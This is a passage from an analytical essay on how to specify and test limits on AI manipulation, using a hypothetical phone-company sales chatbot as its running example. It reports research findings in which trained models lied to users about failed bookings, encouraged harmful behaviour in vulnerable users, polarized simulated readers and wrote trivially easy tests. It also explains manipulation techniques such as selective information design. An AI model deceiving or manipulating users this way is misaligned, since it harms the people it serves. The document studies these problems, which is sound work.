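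The objective protects only what the author has marked as delicate. A false breakdown that raised sales of B to 60% would score $6, because it works through the customer's beliefs, not her worry. The author could mark those beliefs as delicate too, but then the breakdown would score nothing either, and the only profitable route left would be the direct arrow D → Y, which stands for influences like the pre-ticked box. This would push the chatbot towards influence that bypasses the customer's mind, so it seems better to leave beliefs out of the delicate state and cover them with a separate rule about accuracy.

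The score also depends on a good estimate of the natural course. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to simulate what would happen under a policy the designer trusts. Where that isn't possible, they suggest using a rule for how the state usually changes, or freezing the state at its current value. Some simulation is hard to avoid, because experiments can't identify path-specific effects beyond a single step.

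Everitt and colleagues had earlier proposed a form of freezing, in which a recommender is rewarded for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that people also change on their own. Someone who becomes interested in politics for reasons unrelated to the recommender would still get hardly any political articles, because the frozen model describes their old preferences. Updating the model from the user's clicks would fix this, but those clicks partly reflect earlier recommendations, so the incentive to influence the user could return.

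Carroll and colleagues distinguish between removing an incentive and hiding it. Removing it means changing what the system can do or what it gains, for instance by preventing the chatbot from writing free text. A path-specific objective hides the incentive, because frightened customers still buy more of plan B but the company trains the chatbot as if they didn't. If the company later fine-tunes the chatbot on actual sales, the incentive returns, so any certificate should lapse.

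### Barging past and drifting anyway

Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea in a small artificial world where an agent tries to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long route takes so much time that only a small reward is left. A person stands on the short route, next to a river, and the agent can push them into the water. The person's position is the delicate state.

| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
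|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, end | Reward 1, end |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, end |
| Barge | Reward 0, person falls in | Nothing happens |

A standard agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short way and collects 10. The corrected agent calculates its rewards as if the person would stay on the path whatever the agent did. The short way would then earn 0, so it takes the long way and collects 1. The low score is intended, since the reward leaves out the harm to the person. If the designers had known to include a penalty of 11 for pushing the person, the standard agent's choice would have scored −1 and the corrected agent's would still have scored 1.

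In another version, the agent took a random action 10% of the time and so occasionally knocked the person into the river by accident. It then took the short way, and its average reward rose to 1.43. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as often desirable, because the agent responds to the world as it is. But it is a serious gap in a specification against manipulation, because the corrected objective removes the reward for creating a weakness but still rewards exploiting an existing one. For example, the customer who was already lying awake worrying about losing touch with his daughter did not get that worry from the chatbot. With Z frozen at its current level, a message that exploits the worry keeps its full score.

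Their other experiment used a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who clicked became more loyal to the platform, and by assumption all users became more interested in the topics they saw. The training process regularly replaced the worst-scoring recommenders with copies of the best. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as something the recommender was allowed to influence, and corrected the score that decided which recommenders to copy. All three ways of estimating the natural course reduced the drift in preferences by similar amounts, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Preferences still drifted, but they drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were completely random.

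The reason is that the simulated users come to like whatever they see. An accurate recommender repeatedly shows people the same topics, so it strengthens their taste for those topics whether or not it has an incentive to. Removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable state to a puzzle box, which opens if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet.

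One counterexample shows that a state isn't stable, but showing that a state is stable seems hard. Farquhar and colleagues describe stability as an empirical matter of degree. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already hold them under pressure from many directions. Worry about data use may be less stable. A chatbot with no incentive to worry anyone might truthfully tell a customer that she nearly reached her limit last month, and she might start checking her usage every evening. No diagram can show how common this is. The path criterion let a verifier do without a model of human cognition, but showing that customers come to no harm requires evidence about how people react.

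### Incentives that training found

Even if a diagram contains an incentive, ordinary training might never produce a system that acts on it, so Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish two properties. User tampering is "learnable" if the recommender has an instrumental goal to change the user's hidden interests. A recommender "exploits" it if, in at least one state, its policy recommends something different from what the same training would have led it to recommend in a world where recommendations don't affect people's interests. An engineer with a simulator could check the second property by retraining the recommender with that effect switched off and comparing the two policies. Like the path criterion, this comparison would flag useful differences as well as harmful ones.

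They trained a simple learning algorithm to make 30 recommendations in a row to simulated users, choosing from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing news source. One user began with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and 10% for each of the others. Based on research into polarization, they assumed that articles from the opposing side would make partisan users more attached to their own. With left-leaning users, the algorithm spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying their political leaning. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on, and in the second half switched to left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more than before. It did the reverse with right-leaning users and did not use this strategy on centrists, whom its recommendations couldn't shift. A crude policy that tried sources at random for a while and then stuck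 with the most popular one earned similar rewards, so polarizing users increased the reward very little. Training still produced the polarizing strategy every time they repeated it.

The researchers designed the simulated users so that they could be polarized, so the result shows only that an algorithm can find such a strategy when one exists. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used a more realistic setup in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip for a user, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error. After training, it told them that the booking had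 succeeded, or tried to talk them out of going.

In a therapy setting, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of users willing to reward harmful encouragement, and hinted in those users' background details that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2% and to treat everyone else properly. Standard benchmarks for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original. A phone company that tested its chatbot on average customers could miss the same pattern, and a limit on average effects, such as the 5-point limit on sales of B, would probably miss it too.

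The attempted fixes worked only partly. Mixing in safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations helped more, but in the booking setting the trained model mainly switched from lying to steering users away from the trip, which is harder to notice. All the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues argue that the harmful behaviour could arise even if only a small minority of real users gave ratings like the simulated ones. This seems plausible, though their experiments can't show how large that minority is.

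Later work extends the concern to commercial goals and more personal systems. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports misaligned behaviour in language models optimized to win sales, votes and social media engagement. Those models also trained on simulated audiences, and the researchers then tested whether the results carried over to real people's preferences. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours personalization but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system could gradually shift users' preferences towards commercially valuable ones while appearing to serve their wishes. The warning is an argument and not a finding, but a sales chatbot with a long memory would have the incentive it describes.

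For long conversations, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes removing the incentive to use one step to set up later ones. Training rewards each step for its immediate result plus an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later, and never for what actually happens later. The paper uses the path criterion to prove that, at each step, the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives it an incentive to control all of them. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. It learned to write trivially easy tests under ordinary training but not under MONA.

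For the phone company, this would mean that flattery in the third message is rewarded only if the overseer approves of the flattery itself, even if it leads to a sale in the fifteenth. But the system would still have an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current message, and Farquhar, Varma and colleagues say that MONA can't prevent sycophancy, because a single flattering reply can earn a high rating on its own. The therapy conversations that Williams and colleagues simulated were only one reply long, so there was no later step for MONA to exclude from the reward.

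## Specifying a limit on preference change against a baseline

A rule about incentives restricts what training rewards, but people can change even when training doesn't reward the change. In the recommender simulation by Farquhar and colleagues, users' tastes drifted under completely random recommendations. Whoever writes the specification can instead limit the change itself, by comparing how a person develops with the system to how she would have developed without it.

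### Influence as a difference from inaction

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll and colleagues formalize this comparison by extending the Markov decision process to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It tracks both the outside state s, such as the plan a customer is on, and her cognitive state θ (her preferences, beliefs and emotions). The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probabilities of their next values. Each cognitive state has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′).

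An ordinary process has one reward function, so each event gets one score. Here, each event gets a score from every cognitive state, including those the person isn't in at the time. For example, a calm customer can have a view on whether the phone company should send her reassuring messages if she becomes anxious.

The baseline is an inaction policy π₀, which does nothing at every step. Under π₀ the person's cognitive state still follows some path θ₀, θ₁, and so on, because people change anyway. A policy π influences her if it changes the probabilities of these paths:

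P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π₀)

An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for it influences the user. This concept is broader than an instrumental control incentive because it includes side effects. For example, if every message that maximizes a company's revenue also spoils the customer's mood, the company's objective creates an incentive for influence under this definition, even if her mood has no effect on revenue.

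Since the definition has no tolerance, a specification also needs a measure of distance between the two distributions and a maximum distance. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes "bounded influence", which caps both the size and the speed of a person's divergence from a reference policy. The cap on speed would allow a chatbot to shift someone's tastes over a year by an amount that would be forbidden in one evening.

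The definition differs from the everyday idea of influence. θ includes beliefs, so correcting a customer's mistake about her data use counts as influence. A pre-ticked box that sells her plan B through inertia may not count, because it can change what she buys without changing her state of mind.

Like percentages, the definition can also miss changes that cancel out. Suppose that, among otherwise similar customers, a chatbot reassured everyone who would have come to worry about data and made the same number of others worry. The distribution would not change. Detecting this would require knowing what would have happened to each customer under the baseline. Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024) point out in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* that such questions about individuals have no unique answer in these models, because different background conditions can produce the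 same observed history.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

If people's standards can change, someone has to decide which standards a system should serve. Carroll and colleagues call a process normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal by the standards of every cognitive state the person could reach. In their main example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which puts him in an "influenced" state, or do nothing, which returns him to his "natural" state.

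| Who is scoring | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | +100 |

The payoffs come from a second story in the paper's appendix, which has the same mathematics. Natural Bob wants the system never to show him the theories, even if he comes to believe them. Influenced Bob wants it always to show them, so no policy is best for both.

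Suppose the system maximizes Bob's approval at each moment. He begins in his natural state, so the first exposure scores −100. After that he is a believer, and each further exposure scores +100.

| Number of steps | Total for always doing nothing | Total for always showing theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 |

Doing nothing wins over one or two steps, and influence wins from three steps on. (Two of the appendix's tables imply that influence pays sooner, but that doesn't follow from these payoffs.)

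If Bob really objected to becoming a believer, his score for the first exposure should arguably reflect all the years he would spend as one. The score would then be far below −100, and influencing him would not be worthwhile. But influenced Bob could raise his own scores in response, and natural Bob could lower his again. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting, and the adjustments have no natural stopping point.

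Their other example does not depend on such a conflict. Suppose a person scores inaction 5 and influence 0 in her original state, and 25 and 20 in her changed state. She prefers inaction by 5 points in both states. Over two steps, inaction earns 10. Influencing her first and then doing nothing earns 0 + 25 = 25, because her changed self scores both actions higher. A system that maximizes her approval would therefore change her, even though she would object both before and after the change.

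### Long and short horizons

Bob's case suggests a simple precaution of training systems only on short-term results. A theorem by Carroll and colleagues seems to support it. The theorem covers finite processes without randomness in which the person has two possible cognitive states and the system can move her permanently from the first to the second. If some policy earns a higher long-run average reward per step after the change than any policy could earn without changing her, then for a long enough horizon, every policy that maximizes moment-by-moment approval will change her.

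This is because changing her causes a one-time loss, while the advantage grows with every step. The same applies to revenue. Suppose making a customer permanently anxious costs the phone company $5 in the first month, because the customer is annoyed, and brings in 50 cents in every month after that. The company breaks even ten months after the first. Training would therefore discourage the worrying messages if it used a quarter's revenue, but reward them if it used two years' revenue.

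The theorem doesn't specify how long the horizon must be, and its conditions don't depend on whether the influence is bad. A language course that is tedious at first and enjoyable once the pupil can read novels would also meet them. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, because he can return to his natural state, although influence brings the same kind of gain in his case.

A short horizon can encourage clickbait. Consider a recommender that can show news or clickbait. Clickbait earns more reward immediately but leaves users disillusioned, which lowers later rewards. A system that looks one step ahead always shows clickbait to a user who still trusts it. With a longer horizon, the best policy is to show news until the last step and then clickbait, since there are no later rewards to reduce. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But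 a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait may also be long enough for a system to learn to make users addicted.

It can also be hard to tell what horizon a system has. Some recommenders pick whichever video they predict will lead to the longest viewing session, without explicit planning. Carroll and colleagues show that if engineers repeatedly retrain such a system on the results of its own choices, and its predictions are accurate enough, it converges to the policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning would find. A specification that limits the horizon therefore has to cover the metric and the retraining as well as the algorithm.

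### Eight objectives

Since no horizon is safe in general, Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that differ mainly in whose judgement counts. They use "self" to mean the person in a particular cognitive state. The last column of the table lists conditions under which inaction is the only optimal policy.

| Objective | Whose judgement scores each step | Influence it still rewards | When only inaction passes |
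|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self at that step | Moving people into states that give higher scores | Influence can't repay its cost in the time available |
| Final reward | The self at the end | Winning people over by the end, whatever they wanted before | Nothing else would get a rating as high at the end |
| Initial reward | The self at the start | Keeping people as they were, or changing them to fulfil an old wish | The original self likes inaction best |
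| Natural shifts reward | The self that inaction would have produced by that step | Whatever that self would want, even if the real one suffers | The selves that inaction would produce like it best overall |
| Constrained real-time reward | The self at that step, but the policy may not alter the natural evolution | None | Every alternative would alter the natural evolution |
| Myopic reward | The present self, ignoring later steps | Influence that pays at once, such as clickbait | Nothing else scores as well on the next step |
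| Privileged reward | One self that the designer has chosen | Anything the chosen self approves of | The chosen self likes inaction best |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become | Changes that no self rates below inaction | Each alternative looks worse than inaction to some self |

Several of these objectives resemble existing practice. Recommenders trained on clicks roughly maximize real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. A phone company that trained its chatbot on a satisfaction survey after each chat would come close to maximizing final reward. Final reward is the most permissive objective in Bob's case, since influencing him scores higher even over a single step. Influenced Bob assigns the exposure a reward of 100, while natural Bob assigns inaction only 10.

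Scoring by the initial self removes the incentive to make people easier to please, but it can favor pushing someone into a life they hate. Carroll and colleagues give an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. By his original standards, the best policy is to push him into poetry and keep him there, even though his new self scores every step at −10. The natural shifts objective gives the same result, because without the system he would have kept his ambition. Initial reward can also lock people into their earlier preferences. If Bob was already a believer when the system learned his preferences, and something else later changed his mind, the optimal policy would make him a believer again.

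Constrained real-time reward rules out influence completely, but in most of the paper's examples it leaves inaction as the only optimal policy.

These eight objectives are all meant to serve the user, but a chatbot trained on revenue from plan B isn't, so choosing well among the eight would solve only part of the phone company's problem.

### Unambiguous desirability

ParetoUD, the last objective in the table, is the attempt by Carroll and colleagues to permit good influence without having to define it. The "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as inaction:

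E_π[total reward by R_θ] ≥ E_π₀[total reward by R_θ], for every reachable θ

ParetoUD then picks any such policy that can't be improved for one self without making it worse for another. The condition extends the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's suggestion that a nudge is acceptable if the person would approve of it both before and after. Approval afterwards isn't enough on its own, because the nudge may have produced it.

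The condition does allow some influence. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Every possible Taylor agrees that staying undecided is the worst outcome, so an AI system may persuade Taylor to take up either career. In Bob's case, natural Bob vetoes the conspiracy theories, and only inaction meets the condition. Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD will often recommend inaction.

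The veto also gets stronger as systems become more persuasive, because it belongs to every self that at least one policy could produce, even if the deployed system never would. If a chatbot could turn a customer into someone who despises phone contracts, it would need that possible self's approval for every sale. A leaflet would need far fewer approvals because it can produce far fewer selves.

In Taylor's case, by contrast, the condition may be too permissive. It doesn't determine which career the system should favour, so a system paid by a cookery school could push cooking every time. Similarly, suppose the baseline is having no phone plan, and every self would rather have either plan than none. The condition then allows the chatbot to always sell B to customers whose selves don't all prefer the same plan.

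Checking any of this requires knowing a lot about people. Carroll and colleagues assume that people's reward functions and the way people move between them are known, and argue that choosing an objective is still a problem even then. They suggest learning both in practice by collecting judgements from many different people, assuming that people in the same cognitive state judge and change in the same way. For unambiguous desirability, the data would have to cover every cognitive state a customer could reach.

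### Estimating shifts before deployment

A limit on distance needs only a prediction of how preferences will change under the new system and under the baseline. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) showed how to make such predictions from a platform's existing records of the lists of items it showed and the items users picked.

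Nobody observes preferences directly, so the method needs a choice model, a rule that gives the probability of each pick for any given preferences. The researchers used a standard one, in which the probability of picking an item rises exponentially with how much the user values it. They trained a neural network to estimate a user's current preferences from the user's history, so that the choice model, given those estimates, predicted the actual picks. To test a new recommender, they let it recommend items, used the trained model to simulate the user's pick, added that pick to the history and repeated the process.

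They then defined two "safe shifts", meaning preference changes they had some reason to trust. One was no change from the initial preferences, and the other was the change that would occur under random recommendations, a stand-in for having no recommender. The distance from a safe shift is the difference between how much users value the items they picked and how much they would have valued them with the safe preferences. The penalized recommender maximized the sum of three ratings of its items, based on users' current preferences, initial preferences and preferences under random recommendations.

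The test used simulated users who drifted towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. Some preferences made users' choices more predictable, so a recommender could gain by moving users towards them. The table gives total scores for recommenders trained by reinforcement learning directly on these users. The estimated scores come from the neural network, which had only lists and users' picks as data.

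| Items rated by | Unpenalized, true | Unpenalized, estimated | Penalized, true | Penalized, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 7.49 | 5.58 | 5.28 | 5.42 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 1.28 | 6.21 | 5.57 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | −1.09 | 2.05 | 4.57 | 3.88 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 8.91 | 16.05 | 14.87 |

The penalty kept users much closer to the safe shifts but reduced engagement by about 30%. It also worked when the researchers trained the recommender entirely inside the learned model. That recommender reached a true sum of 15.52, compared with 3.36 for an unpenalized one trained the same way.

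The estimates matter more than the averages for certifying a system. They ranked the two recommenders correctly but made the unpenalized one look much safer than it was. If a specification had required a score above zero, measured by the preferences users would have had under random recommendations, the unpenalized recommender would have passed with an estimated score of 2.05, although its true score was −1.09. The method is therefore more useful for choosing between two systems than for showing that one of them meets a fixed limit.

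The estimates also depend on the choice model. If it ignores people's tendency to pick the first option, the estimates will overstate users' preference for plan B when it is listed first. Carroll and colleagues tried the method with one incorrect choice model, and its estimates remained close to the best possible ones. The incorrect model also predicted users' choices less accurately, which could warn designers that something is wrong. But the simulated users chose by a rule of the same general kind as the one in the incorrect model, and real customers may not.

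### How the baseline decides the verdict

In the phone company's case, 30% of customers choose plan B unaided, 45% after the leaflet and 50% after the chatbot. If the specification allows the chatbot to change that share by at most 10 percentage points, the chatbot fails when the baseline is unaided choice, a difference of 20 points, but passes when the baseline is the leaflet, a difference of 5.

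Comparing the chatbot's customers with customers who had no assistant measures its whole effect, including whatever customers learn from it. Using the leaflet as the baseline subtracts the effect of the bare facts, which is closer to what a rule against manipulation is meant to limit, but only if the leaflet is fair. If the company rewrote it to leave out the complaints about B, and 50% of readers then chose B, the chatbot's measured effect would fall to zero. Whoever sets the limit should therefore also write or approve the leaflet.

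An unmodified chatbot is a third possible baseline, and it isolates the effect of the company's instructions. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the instructions to persuade added about 34 points to the share of people who picked a sponsored title. The company's own previous version is a much weaker baseline. Five successive versions could each add 4 points and pass, yet together move 20% of customers.

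It also matters when the baseline starts. Carroll and colleagues note that a platform's earlier recommenders have already shaped its existing users. After a year of sales messages, perhaps 40% of the phone company's customers would choose B without further persuasion, and the chatbot's 20-point effect would look like 10 points. Carroll and colleagues propose inferring each user's initial preferences from later behaviour, then simulating a different history from there. This relies on the human model even more than forward prediction does.

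Social media researchers face the same difficulty. According to Carroll and colleagues, these researchers have compared ranking algorithms with reverse chronological feeds, random recommendations, other algorithms and no platform at all. Even the clickbait example depends on a choice of baseline. It treats showing news as inaction, and the paper it comes from acknowledges that this is somewhat arbitrary.

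A randomized experiment can avoid the modelling, but the chatbot may still affect the baseline group, because customers talk to each other and its users may pass on its advice. *Constructive Alignment* also reviews evidence that asking people about their preferences can change those preferences. For example, people judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate than the equivalent death rate. Both groups should therefore get the same questions, worded the same way. For systems with very many users, the baseline may have to describe a whole population. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) moves towards this by modelling how AI systems interact with social networks and changing surroundings, rather than with a single user.

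### Legitimate change

Even with a perfect baseline, a limit on change would restrict teachers and therapists as well as manipulators. A therapy chatbot would be useless if it left its patients as they would have been without it. Kanwal and Tran point out that many institutions deliberately shape what people want. Schools try to teach fairness and self-control, and public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking.

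Carroll and colleagues argue that no formula can both permit these changes and forbid manipulation based on the structure of the process alone. Their evidence is a second story with the same payoffs as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. When tired, she scores the nudge −100. Once she is exercising, she scores it +100 and wants the trainer to nudge her in future even when she is tired and doesn't want it to.

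If we replace Diana with Bob and the nudge with a conspiracy theory, every number and transition stays the same. A rule that depends only on the mathematics must therefore treat the two cases alike, so it leads the system either to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist or to leave Diana inactive. Many people would want the cases treated differently. Others would say that the trainer should leave Diana alone too, because she has asked it to. They can accept a rule that treats the cases alike, but would still need to explain why a therapist may sometimes press a reluctant patient.

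The obvious reply is that the model leaves out the facts that distinguish the cases, namely whether the system told the truth, whether the person had asked for help changing, and whether she could easily go back. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on such omissions, but doubt that anyone could include everything relevant in practice. They suggest letting people score the change itself as well as its results, so that Diana could say in advance that she wants to become someone who exercises when tired. This would bring the specification closer to a test of endorsement on reflection.

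*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) deals with people whose moral judgements are unstable over time. It also concludes that the right response to a change depends on its mechanism. If someone has thought further and reached a firmer view, an AI system should probably follow the later judgements. If their answers merely fluctuate, it should treat the variation as noise. The answers alone may not show which has happened.

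Relying on the system's operator to say which preference changes are legitimate would be risky. Public health campaigners argue that addiction and misinformation have distorted smokers' preferences. A phone company could similarly argue that only habit keeps customers on plan A, and it would be right about some of them. A tester has to examine how the chatbot changed a particular customer's mind to tell whether she moved to plan B because she learned something or because the chatbot wore her down.

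## Specifying that the user's reasoning is not bypassed

According to the oldest account of manipulation, wearing a customer down is objectionable because it bypasses her reason. This suggests a test in which we keep the reasons a message gives and change everything else about it. If the message works through those reasons, people should make the same choices.

### Changing everything but the reasons

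Suppose we split the phone chatbot's message into two parts. R contains the reasons, such as prices, data allowances and the customer's past use. N contains everything else, such as order, tone and urgency. The specification then requires that changing N alone never changes the probability of any choice y:

P(Y = y | do(R = r, N = n)) = P(Y = y | do(R = r, N = n′)), for all r, n and n′

A tester would check this with pairs of messages that present the same facts differently. One pair might differ only in which plan comes first, and another only in whether the chatbot sounds excited. The tester randomly assigns each customer to read only one version, since someone who has just read one would recognize the facts in the other. If 45% of customers choose plan B when plan A comes first and 52% choose it when plan B comes first, the order accounts for the 7-point difference.

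The test requires no theory of how people think and no view about which plan is better. The tester needs about 1,560 customers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points at the usual 5% significance level. Ten features with two settings each give 1,024 versions, so testing every combination is impractical.

A more serious problem is that people fail the test even when nobody is trying to exploit them. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll and colleagues note that many more people register as organ donors when the form makes them opt out instead of opt in. Neither default is neutral. Wording matters too, since people may respond differently to a medical treatment when they are told its survival rate instead of its death rate. Even a customer who takes whichever plan comes first because she finds the two equally good violates the equation,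 though nothing has gone wrong with her reasoning.

Price lists, leaflets and honest chatbots therefore all fail the property if it is applied strictly. It measures how much presentation affects customers, and a chatbot can't avoid that effect because it has to use some order and tone.

One way to weaken the property is to agree on a set of acceptable presentations and require the chatbot's results to stay close to their average. With the two orders above, the average is 48.5%, so a chatbot that always lists B first is 3.5 points away. Another way is to restrict how the chatbot chooses N. The tester could swap the two plans' profit margins in the chatbot's instructions and see whether the order or tone changes. This test needs no human subjects, but it would miss a preference for B learned in training.

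### What counts as a reason

Both versions still depend on separating R from N, and many features don't clearly belong to either. A true deadline is a reason to decide today, and it also creates urgency. Listing B first may give the customer information if she reasonably supposes that an adviser starts with its recommendation. Rewording may leave the facts unchanged, as when an exclamation mark is removed, or it may change the claim, as when "will" becomes "might". A clearer layout is also hard to classify, because it can change customers' choices by helping them notice that A is cheaper, although the facts are the same. Few people would want to forbid that.

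The phone company could exploit this by putting urgency, popularity and emotional appeals into R. That would leave little in N, so the chatbot would pass almost whatever it wrote. If a strict author put everything except numbers into N, the picture of the diseased lung would fail the test. Asking a language model to sort the features doesn't solve the problem, since somebody still has to tell the model what counts as a reason. The workable option is probably to list the features the test will vary, such as order, defaults and flattery, and to claim nothing about the rest.

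No version of the split deals with the choice of R itself. If a chatbot mentions only the billing complaints about A, it does so in both messages of every pair, so the test never detects the selectivity.

### An ideal reasoner as the standard

A different approach compares the customer's belief after the chat with that of an ideal Bayesian, who starts from the same prior probabilities, sees the same messages and updates by Bayes's rule. If b is the customer's probability that B is the better plan for her, and b\* is the ideal Bayesian's, the specification requires |b − b\*| ≤ ε.

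With this definition, the tester no longer has to sort features by hand, because order and tone affect b\* only as far as they carry information. It also catches some omissions. If the chatbot mentions no complaints about B, an ordinary customer may be reassured, but an ideal reasoner who knows that the chatbot earns more on B will not be. However, the tester needs the customer's prior and the probability that the chatbot would have sent the same message if A had been the better plan. The tester can estimate that probability by running the chatbot many times, but has to get the prior from customers.

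Even someone who reasons perfectly can be steered a long way. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor wants convictions. He chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but must report the results in full.

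With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With one that reveals the truth every time, she convicts 30%. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so for 3/7 of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants:

| Result of the investigation | Guilty | Innocent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points to guilt | 30 | 30 | Convict all 60 |
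| Points to innocence | 0 | 40 | Acquit all 40 |

When the result points to guilt, Bayes's rule gives

P(guilty | result) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

This is just enough to convict, because Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that a judge who is exactly undecided does what the prosecutor wants. The judge convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. She makes no mistake in reasoning. Bayes's rule requires only that her beliefs after the investigation average to her prior, and they do, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3.

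The judge gains nothing from the investigation, because she reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without one.

A phone company's chatbot could do the same with a quiz. Suppose plan B is better than plan A for 30% of customers, each customer knows only that figure, and each takes B if it has at least a 50% chance of being better for her. The quiz returns "heavy user" for everyone who would be better off with B and for 40% of the others. A customer with that result has a 52% chance of being better off with B, so she takes it. The company sells B to 58% of customers, even if it publishes the quiz's error rates, and nearly half of those buyers would have been better off with A.

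Steering customers by selecting the information they get therefore passes a no-bypass test, because their beliefs match the ideal reasoner's exactly and no change in tone or order would alter their choices. An author who wants to forbid the quiz needs a separate rule about R, for example that the chat must improve customers' choices, by their own standards, at least as much as the leaflet does.

In practice, few customers would know the error rates. Many would take "heavy user" as near proof that they need B, so b would be far above b\* and the chatbot would fail. But the company could fix this with a disclosure that would not reduce its sales.

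The benchmark does limit the share of customers that correct reasoning can lead to buy. If everyone starts with probability p and buys only at a higher probability t or above, that share is at most p/t, because a larger share would raise the average belief above p. Here the limit is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. If 75% of these customers bought B, something other than correct updating on information must have moved some of them. This inference depends on how well the tester knows p and t, and real customers won't all have the same values.

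### Logics of influence and manipulation

Logicians have defined influence in terms of what agents bring about, know and believe. Such a definition makes it possible to prove what follows from it and to see exactly which assumptions a verdict about manipulation depends on.

*A STIT Logic Analysis of Social Influence* (Lorini and Sartor, 2014) uses a logic of "seeing to it that". The formula [i stit]φ means that agent i's present choice guarantees φ, whatever anyone else does. The deliberative form, [i dstit]φ, adds that φ wasn't inevitable. X means "at the next moment". Lorini and Sartor prove that [i stit]X[j dstit]φ, the formula one might expect for "i influences j to do φ", can never be true. If a chatbot's message guaranteed the purchase, the purchase would be inevitable by the time the customer acted, so it wouldn't be her deliberate act.

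Their solution is to mark some of each agent's choices as rational, meaning that they fit the agent's preferences:

[i infl j]φ = [i stit]X(j chooses rationally → [j dstit]φ)

Suppose an apple, a banana and a pear are on a table, and a woman likes them in that order. If a man eats the apple, he influences her to eat the banana. She is still free to eat the pear, but that wouldn't be rational. The definition implies that the influenced person can always do otherwise, and that nobody can influence two people to bring about contradictory results.

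Whoever uses the logic has to supply the set of rational choices, because the logic has no rule for deriving them from preferences over outcomes. The definition also covers the wrong kind of influence for a no-bypass rule. It includes threats and bribes, which change what it is rational to do, but excludes the case where a customer takes B only because the chatbot presents it first, even though A suits her better.

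*Influencing Choices by Changing Beliefs* (Bonnet, Leturc and colleagues, 2021) adds beliefs. In its example, a bot sells John a painkiller by telling him that it isn't addictive, which the bot knows to be false. Deriving that the bot influenced John to take the drug takes six premises. These include what John will believe after reading the message, what he regards as good, that he will go by the best outcome he thinks possible, and that the bot knows all this. With a further premise about the drug's actual effects and the bot's knowledge of them, one can also derive malevolent deception. The definition of deception requires the deceiver to believe the claim is false, so a chatbot that truthfully mentions only the complaints about A merely persuades.

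*A Deliberate BIAT Logic for Modeling Manipulations* (Leturc and Bonnet, 2020) gives a formula for manipulation itself, which it defines as deliberately using someone as an instrument while making sure to conceal this from them. Eᵢφ means that i's actions lead to φ, and Eᵢᵈφ means that i brings φ about deliberately. For example, if a driver crashes his car to claim the insurance and someone dies as a side effect, his actions led to the death, but he didn't bring it about deliberately. Kⱼ and Bⱼ stand for what j knows and believes. The table leaves out a clause that allows for i's other aims.

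| Notion | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation (basic form) | Eᵢᵈ(Eⱼφ ∧ ¬KⱼEᵢᵈEⱼφ) | i deliberately gets j to do φ and keeps j from knowing this |
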